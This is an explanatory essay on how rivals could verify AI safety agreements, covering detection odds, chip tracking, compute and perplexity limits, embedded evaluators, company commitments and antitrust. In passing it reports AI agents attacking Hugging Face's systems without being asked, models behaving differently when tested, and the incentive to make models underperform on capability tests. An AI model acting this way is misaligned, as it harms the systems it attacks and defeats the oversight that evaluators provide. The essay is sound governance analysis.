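In North Korea's case, detection worked better than punishment. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it declared. Two years later it agreed to freeze its programme in return for fuel oil and new power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next year, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Only after that test did the Security Council impose its first nuclear sanctions on the country. It later banned most of North Korea's exports, but North Korea tested five more bombs by 2017. China, its main trading partner, did not want it to collapse and enforced the sanctions unevenly.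 In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. The threat of sanctions would probably have been more effective before North Korea had a bomb that it wanted to keep.

The WTO's appeals body stopped working even though nobody had cheated. It needs three judges to hear a case, and every WTO member must consent to each appointment. The United States complained that the judges had exceeded their powers and blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new cases. A government that loses a case can now stop the winner from getting permission to retaliate by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. The European Union, China and others set up a substitute in 2020, but it binds only the countries that join it, and the United States has not joined. A member could disable a tribunal for AI disputes in the same way if each member could veto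 the appointment of judges.

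## How can rivals check that a safety rule for AI is being kept?

Deposits, tariffs and expulsion deter a government or company only if it expects to get caught. Verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a rule, is meant to catch violators. It doesn't have to uncover every breach, but it must make getting caught likely enough that cheating isn't worth the risk.

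### How likely must detection be?

Suppose a government gains g from a breach that nobody detects and ends up worse off by L if inspectors detect it. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)g − pL on average, so it doesn't pay when

p ≥ g/(g + L)

If undetected cheating gains a rival g = 10 and being caught loses it L = 30, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain were 90 and the loss stayed the same, inspectors would need a 75% chance of detecting it.

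Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If five independent checks each catch 30% of breaches, a breach escapes all five about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so together they catch about 83%. They catch fewer if they share blind spots. If half of all breaches are invisible to every check, a check that catches 30% overall must catch 60% of the visible ones. Five such checks, otherwise independent, catch only about 49% of all breaches. A cheat who knows the blind spot will use it without being caught. A power meter and a whistleblower fail for different reasons, so together they may be more useful than five kinds of power meter.

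More checks bring more false alarms. If five independent checks each wrongly flag an honest party 5% of the time, at least one will do so in about 23% of that party's inspections. Inspectors should therefore investigate an alarm before anyone is penalized.

### Detection in time

The 25% figure applies only if a cheater loses the prize when caught. If inspectors arrive too late, the cheater keeps the prize of 10 despite the penalty of 30, and the chance of detection has to be 33%. If the prize also shields the cheater from punishment, as North Korea's bomb did, even certain detection may not deter cheating.

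The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, aims for "timely detection", which means noticing missing material before a state could turn it into a bomb. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Its traditional goal is to detect the loss of that much within a month if the plutonium is ready to use, and within three months if it is still inside spent reactor fuel.

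In AI, the equivalent deadline depends on how long a training run takes. Rules often measure a run by its compute, the total number of operations the chips perform, and a common threshold is 10^26 (1 followed by 26 zeros). Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 100,000 of them would reach that threshold in about 29 days. A monthly inspection could come after the run had finished. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take more than nine months. Newer, faster chips shorten these times.

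A training violation discovered late is also harder to correct than a nuclear one. Inspectors can seal a store of plutonium, but a finished model is a file, and its owner can hide copies. Continuous monitoring is therefore a better way to check a limit on training than occasional inspections.

### Why a state might refuse inspection

Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying with an arms agreement, but what they see may also help an enemy attack that state. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Iraq had reason to worry about it in the 1990s, when American intelligence used UN inspections to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in the arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War. Together, these three cases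 make up almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

The secrets that inspection exposes can prevent an agreement that both sides want. Suppose the agreement is worth 12 to a government, and each percentage point in the chance of detecting cheating exposes secrets worth 0.4. If a 25% chance is enough, the government loses secrets worth 10 and signs. If the temptation to cheat is greater and the chance has to reach 50%, it would lose secrets worth 20, so it refuses. A method that exposed half as much would reduce the loss to 10 and make the agreement possible again. Satellites similarly helped with the missile limits of 1972, because the Soviet Union and the United States could use them to count each other's launchers without entering a base.

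AI is a hard case because an inspector could steal a working copy of the model, whereas no one inspecting a missile base could leave with a missile. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes a possible solution called privacy-preserving computation. One government runs agreed code on its private data, and the other can confirm that the right code ran on the right data without seeing that data. A government could use this to show that its model had passed a safety test without handing over the model. Today's chips can do a limited version of this, but probably not securely enough to withstand an attack by a determined state.

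### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that developers have described their declared work accurately, and that no undeclared work is going on in known or hidden data centres. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so it would not apply to most universities and small firms.

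Rivals could start by tracking chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends this over searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain for chips is narrow and developers can increasingly link many small sites to act as one large one. Inspectors could immediately begin counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, servers around the world could locate chips by sending them signals and timing the replies. A reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from within 150 kilometres, since no signal travels faster than light. This method fails if somebody extracts a chip's secret key and uses it to reply from another device.

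Either method needs a reliable starting count, and smuggling makes that difficult. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s and one developer held them, they could perform 10^26 operations in three weeks. The chips are probably scattered among many buyers, but a count limited to new chips would miss them all.

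Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are being used for. Power meters show how heavily a data centre is being used, but they are much less useful for telling whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish the two if a state were trying to disguise the work.

Records give rivals a partial check. The operator logs what every chip has done, and inspectors work out whether the hours they can't confirm would be enough for a forbidden training run. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 95% of them, 3.6 million remain unconfirmed. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million chip-hours, so the operator would need about 19 months of unconfirmed hours to complete it.

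A training log could be false, so inspectors would rerun parts of the recorded training on other computers. If the log has 1,000 segments, 20 of them false, and inspectors rerun 50 at random, they have about a 64% chance of hitting at least one false segment. The other computers must be at a site that both governments trust not to leak code or data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

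Other methods need less trust. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices examined by both sides that compare the data passing between chips with the declared work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that controls how information moves, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could exchange enough data with the outside to serve customers but too little to join a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

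### What staff could reveal

People can report what sensors miss. If 200 employees know about a secret training run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only 20 know, the chance is 18%. Real employees' decisions are less independent than this calculation assumes, because they may share a loyalty or fear the same police. The number who need to know may also shrink as AI models take over more of the research.

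Interviews and whistleblower schemes have a long history and need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues point out that the success of these methods depends on how many people are complicit in a violation and how well they lie. Inspected states may also refuse to cooperate. An agreement can treat refusal itself as a breach, as the IAEA did in 1993 after North Korea kept inspectors out of two suspected waste sites.

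| Check | How ready it is | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Could start now, given access | Where data centres are and how large |
| Chips that report their location | Needs chips that resist tampering | Approximate location |
| Power meters and other sensors | Analysis and tamper-proofing unfinished | How hard a site is working, and when |
| Network taps | Needs new, jointly examined devices | Traffic between chips, unless the device keeps it sealed |
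| Rerunning samples of work | Needs a site that both sides trust | Code and data, if that site leaks |
| Logs kept by the chips themselves | Some features exist, but not secure against a state | Potentially everything the chip does |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Could start soon | Whatever staff know |
| National intelligence | In use already | Whatever spies can find, without consent |

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers: chip security features, network taps, sensors combined with reruns, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, and that the six would be largely independent. Independence is more plausible for people and sensors than for two devices from the same supplier. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial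 progress.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far off that is. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, makes pessimistic assumptions and still finds that many agreements could be verifiable without speculative technology, although some would need major investment. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they survey need years of development, but that one kind of tamper-resistant add-on could be ready for existing chips in less than two years. Both findings can hold, because a check can be feasible before anyone has built it. A treaty signed soon would have to rely mainly on visits, interviews and intelligence.

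Chinese and Western researchers have begun working together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn general goals into checkable claims, and sort the ways of checking them into three approaches. Oversight-based checks include visits and interviews, proof-based checks include sealed computations and reruns, and infrastructure-based checks include monitoring of chips and data centres. The paper recommends combining the three approaches, which it says vary in maturity.

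It also calls for research that both countries trust. This may matter as much as the technology, since China has little reason to trust a monitoring device designed in the United States, and vice versa.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The most advanced real-world test of verification is taking place inside American companies. In September 2026, Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, similar to the access that bank supervisors have when regulators place them inside some banks. He called this the key step in making any commitment to limit the pace of AI development verifiable. The promise came after a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's.

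Outsiders have usually tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They also reveal little about how well a company supervises the models it uses internally, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

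Anthropic began giving this access in October to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees moved into the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove some sensitive details. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for this work. Anthropic's announcement of that partnership, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), acknowledged that there were no standards yet for access or reporting and no settled way to fund evaluators. An evaluator that depends on a company's money has a reason to judge that company leniently.

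OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September, but the company has granted less. In November it announced pilots with METR and three other organisations.

Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. They also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

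The research lab Transluce is running a six-week embedded assessment pilot with OpenAI, starting in early December, without payment. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access, although Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation will see those results. This is a serious gap for any agreement to limit the pace of AI development, because a company secretly breaking the limit would do so with a model it used only internally.

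Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of the "employee-like" access Altman promised. The terms may still satisfy the voluntary White House accord, which asks companies only to work with independent evaluators. Because "employee-like" has no agreed definition, Altman's critics can't prove a breach. A treaty would therefore have to list the rooms, records and people that inspectors may see.

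### What the public evidence missed

METR's first reports show how much a reviewer's findings depend on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. METR had no embedded access for this review and worked only from an internal version of the company's report. It tentatively agreed with the claim, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too confident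 in that monitoring, even if everything in it was true.

Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for the danger that AI would speed up AI research too much. In November, with deeper access, METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

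The public cannot check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states the evaluators' main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers catch up. This is a version of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Americans who trust METR can accept its word, but a Chinese official has no such reason to, so an international agreement would need evaluators whom both governments had chosen.

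### What should the rule measure?

Inspectors can only check a rule written in terms of something they can observe. Compute is an attractive measure because it leaves physical traces in chips and electricity use, and laws already use it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A threshold of 10^26 operations no longer identifies frontier models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than that, some far less, including models that advanced the frontier. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that McCandlish also said people often overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. If outsiders misjudge an American company that publishes a good deal about itself, they are unlikely to do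 better with a secretive one, so a limit on compute needs on-site inspectors.

A fixed limit on training compute also loosens as methods improve. If the compute needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in two years, which 10,000 H100s can perform in a month. The limit would have to fall every year to remain as strict, and each cut would bring more data centres under inspection, including smaller ones. A draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training. This addresses the problem directly, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect such research than to count chips.

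OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing shared limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers often report its logarithm, called the loss, and lower numbers are better for both. Unlike compute, perplexity reflects improvements in method, so a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it much better than compute alone.

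Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss describes a model after the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward at tasks such as writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures Kaplan used, including scores on an index of general capability.

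| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A treaty forbidding any loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses also scored 130, 133 and 140. A cap on loss would therefore push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous route.

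Perplexity is also easy to game. Training choices and the test's format can shift the score without any real change in what the model can do. Companies also measure perplexity on their own data, so outsiders can compare how companies' scores change over time, but not the scores themselves. A common test would make the scores comparable, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the model they tested was the company's best.

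Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. These measures track the danger more closely than compute or loss, but they are harder to verify from outside. Satellites can't show, for example, what share of a company's research its models are doing. Capability tests are also less reliable because a developer near a limit would want its model to score badly.

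Negotiators might do best to use compute to choose which projects inspectors visit, and then use capability tests and evidence from staff to decide whether a project has to slow down. The compute threshold for a visit could be well below 10^26 operations, because an unnecessary visit does much less harm than an unnecessary halt. Deciding whether a project has to slow down involves judgment, so the parties would need to agree in advance who decides and what happens if the evidence is unclear.

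## Can competing AI companies hold one another to safety promises?

AI companies have been making public safety promises since 2023, usually without deciding who would judge whether they kept them. In 2026 the promises became more ambitious, as the heads of several rival companies said the industry should slow down.

### Promises and scores since 2023

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House, with no penalties for breaking them. Among other things, they promised to let outsiders test their models and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

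In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and graded all 16 companies on what each had made public. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Because the scores measure disclosure, a company with excellent but secret security would also get zero. The scores show how little a rival could have checked, but they are only indirect evidence of how many promises the companies broke.

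At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, agreed to publish frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release any model whose risks they couldn't keep below an intolerable level. The frameworks were due by February 2025. In March, METR counted 12 companies that had published one, and nobody had penalized the other eight. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published detailed safety information. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and the lawmakers had no way to take the matter further.

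The frameworks also leave each company to judge itself. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the risk level that OpenAI's policy calls "critical". OpenAI has pledged to pause development at that level until it can build better controls. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had reached the threshold, although it had shut down the research prototype involved. Only OpenAI could decide whether the threshold had been reached, even though it had the most to lose from deciding that it had.

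### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A company that follows a strict safety rule while its rivals ignore theirs gets the sucker's payoff. To guard against this, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

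This is a mild form of reciprocity, with the usual drawback that the response adds to the danger. The response could also spread from company to company. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, every company starts at 8, and each allows itself to fall to one point above its least careful rival. If a newcomer enters at 2, all the others could then drop to 3. OpenAI's test for added risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI applies the test itself.

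Anthropic made a similar change. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up, regardless of what its rivals did. The February 2026 revision dropped that pledge and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It kept a promise to delay only for cases where Anthropic was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

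The argument is reasonable, and the new promise may be more believable because it requires less of Anthropic under pressure. But rivals who had counted on Anthropic to stop lost that assurance, and they had no right to object because Anthropic could rewrite its policy whenever it liked. Investors seem not to have minded much, given the company's valuation when it went public nine months later.

Some promises to slow down apply only if other developers slow down too. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as expecting that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. To see the effect of such a condition, suppose there are six developers. Each one that slows down loses 3 in business but makes all six safer, which is worth 1 to each of them.

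| Developers slowing down | Payoff to each that slows | Payoff to each that races |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | – |

A developer that slows down alone gets −2, so nobody wants to go first. Suppose developers can sign a promise that takes effect only once five have signed. A signer gets at least 2 if the promise takes effect and 0 if it doesn't, so it no longer has to fear slowing down alone and can't end up worse off than in the current race.

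The temptation to cheat remains. If five companies have slowed down, one that secretly speeds up again gets 4 instead of 2. It wouldn't gain by quitting openly, because the number would fall below five and the promise would lapse, leaving everyone with 0. But deterring secret cheating still takes inspectors. If discovery ends the agreement for good and δ is 0.9, the chance of discovery must be at least about 11% per period, the same as for the two companies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

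Even that assumes the others would let the agreement end. The four honest companies would get 1 each by continuing without the cheat and nothing by ending it, so they would be tempted to waive the condition, much like the loyal members of Barrett's environmental treaties. And if all six had signed, one could leave openly and get 5 instead of 3, since five would remain. Requiring all six to take part would fix that, but then a single holdout could block the agreement.

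*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, uses evidence of danger as the trigger instead. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers pause related work once notified. They resume when adequate precautions are in place. A company that reports a dangerous result would then lose less ground to its rivals and have less reason to hide the result. In a survey of 51 experts that the proposal cites, 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though these answers don't commit any company to doing so.

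### From an open letter to a White House accord

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development in case they were needed. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Early figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, put the share of staff who signed at about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI was absent. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

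Its modest request made it easier to sign, but some critics thought it too modest. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that it played down the danger, and said that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge was safe, the authorities would close it immediately.

On 12 September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators employee-like access. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help where the law would otherwise prevent this. Finally, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen strictly in that order. Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures.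 Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which was the only one it could take alone without falling behind.

Altman answered within a day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to match the evaluator pledge, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Public assurances like these could be enough in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, and ABC News listed several reasons to expect the latter, including the profit motive, competition with China and President Trump's opposition.

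The government's answer came on 29 September, when Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for AI. Mascellino lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

| Layer | Its task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems |
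| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems found |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three and make sure that problems are fixed |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord mentions possible future laws, but it creates no legal duties, states no penalty and doesn't limit the pace of development. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive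 order and industry accord*, 2026).

In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following these voluntarily, and hoped to formalize them over time. Until it does, outsiders will struggle to say what would count as a breach.

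On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). With a series of small limits instead of one large one, each company risks less at every stage and can see how the others behave before going on. But somebody has to decide what "adequate" means, and OpenAI's suggested measure, perplexity, misses much of what makes models capable.

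### Who would notice a breach, and who would respond?

These promises differ most in who could catch a violator and what would happen next.

| Promise | Who could detect a breach | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| White House (2023) and Seoul (2024) commitments | Anyone who reads what companies publish | Bad publicity |
| A company's own framework | Mainly the company | Whatever the company decides |
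| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, as far as their access allows | Published criticism, with some details removed |
| White House Accord | Internal staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | The board sees that the problem is fixed |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Not settled | Not settled |

Under the accord, every report goes to the board of the company it covers. If an auditor found that Meta's controls had failed, Google would have no right to know. In effect, the six companies made separate promises on the same day, and none can enforce another's.

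Better detection wouldn't be enough either. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Someone inside the company had noticed the problem, but the people with the power to act chose not to, and rival companies couldn't respond because they never saw the warnings.

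A rival that did learn of a breach would have few good responses. It could speed up its own work, which would bring back the danger, or publicize the breach and hope to win over customers and staff. Nvidia might have the strongest response, since it could refuse to sell chips to a violator, but the accord doesn't call for this, and Nvidia would lose a large customer. If the other signatories pressed Nvidia to refuse, the violator could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

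### Can competition push standards up?

David Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects to companies setting their own pace. His objection is strong because everyone bears the risk of an accident, while the companies that choose the speed collect most of the profit from going faster. A slowdown designed by the leaders may also preserve their lead. Some people in the industry share part of this worry. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, explaining why he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, said that democratic processes should decide the pace of progress.

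Amodei replies that a responsible company can start a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. No company has to punish another, because each copies the practice for its own benefit.

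There is some evidence that they can. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's first, and Altman matched the evaluator pledge within a day. But OpenAI then gave its evaluators much less access than Anthropic did, and both companies have since loosened their frameworks with their rivals in mind. Pressure from competitors seems to work best for practices that recruits can see and that don't slow a company down much. It would work less well for a pause, since some of the best researchers might leave for a company that was still training models.

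Amodei also admits that a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. A sceptic could fairly reply that this reasoning gives Anthropic a safety argument for staying ahead, which its investors want anyway.

### The antitrust problem

Companies that want to enforce a slowdown among themselves would need to monitor one another and punish anyone who sped up. Cartels use the same methods to keep prices high, and competition law exists partly to stop them. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, whatever the motive. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. An illegal agreement is harder to keep, since no court will enforce it and the parties may owe damages for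 honouring it.

The risk became concrete on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged harm as falling on paying subscribers. The plaintiffs want an injunction and three times their losses.

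*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint contains no leaked documents, but it cites a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They use Amodei's remark that some conversations would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

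A company is free to slow down on its own, but if it announces that it will slow down when its rivals do, it may appear to be inviting them to collude. Such conditional promises remove the fear of slowing down alone, but they are also the most exposed to lawsuits.

Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. The Justice Department,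 for example, can state in a letter whether it would challenge a particular plan.

One of these experts doubted that safety could count in a slowdown's favour at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement to slow AI down because racing is unsafe would rely on a very similar argument.

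The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption broad enough to allow a coordinated slowdown, but some critics distrust their motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". The Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An American exemption also wouldn't apply in Europe. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only comparable safe harbour since then covers sustainability standards.

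Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Sharing test results or accident reports leaves companies free to compete and would probably be legal under the rule of reason, especially with the updated guidance Lawfare recommends. A joint speed limit restricts competition directly, and companies would be unwise to enforce one without legal protection. If a government imposed the limit, they would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with one another.

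### What domestic law adds, and where it stops

American states have begun to provide that legal cover for the easier obligations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, although the company still writes it and can weaken it by publishing the change and its reasons. Developers must also send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which outside testers often can't see.

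New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

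New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is small for a large AI company. Even if the authorities caught every violation, a fine of that size would deter only breaches worth less than $1 million to the company. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion. Regulators can also order a model off the European market. The Act applies to foreign companies only if they offer their models in the EU, so it does much less to constrain a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

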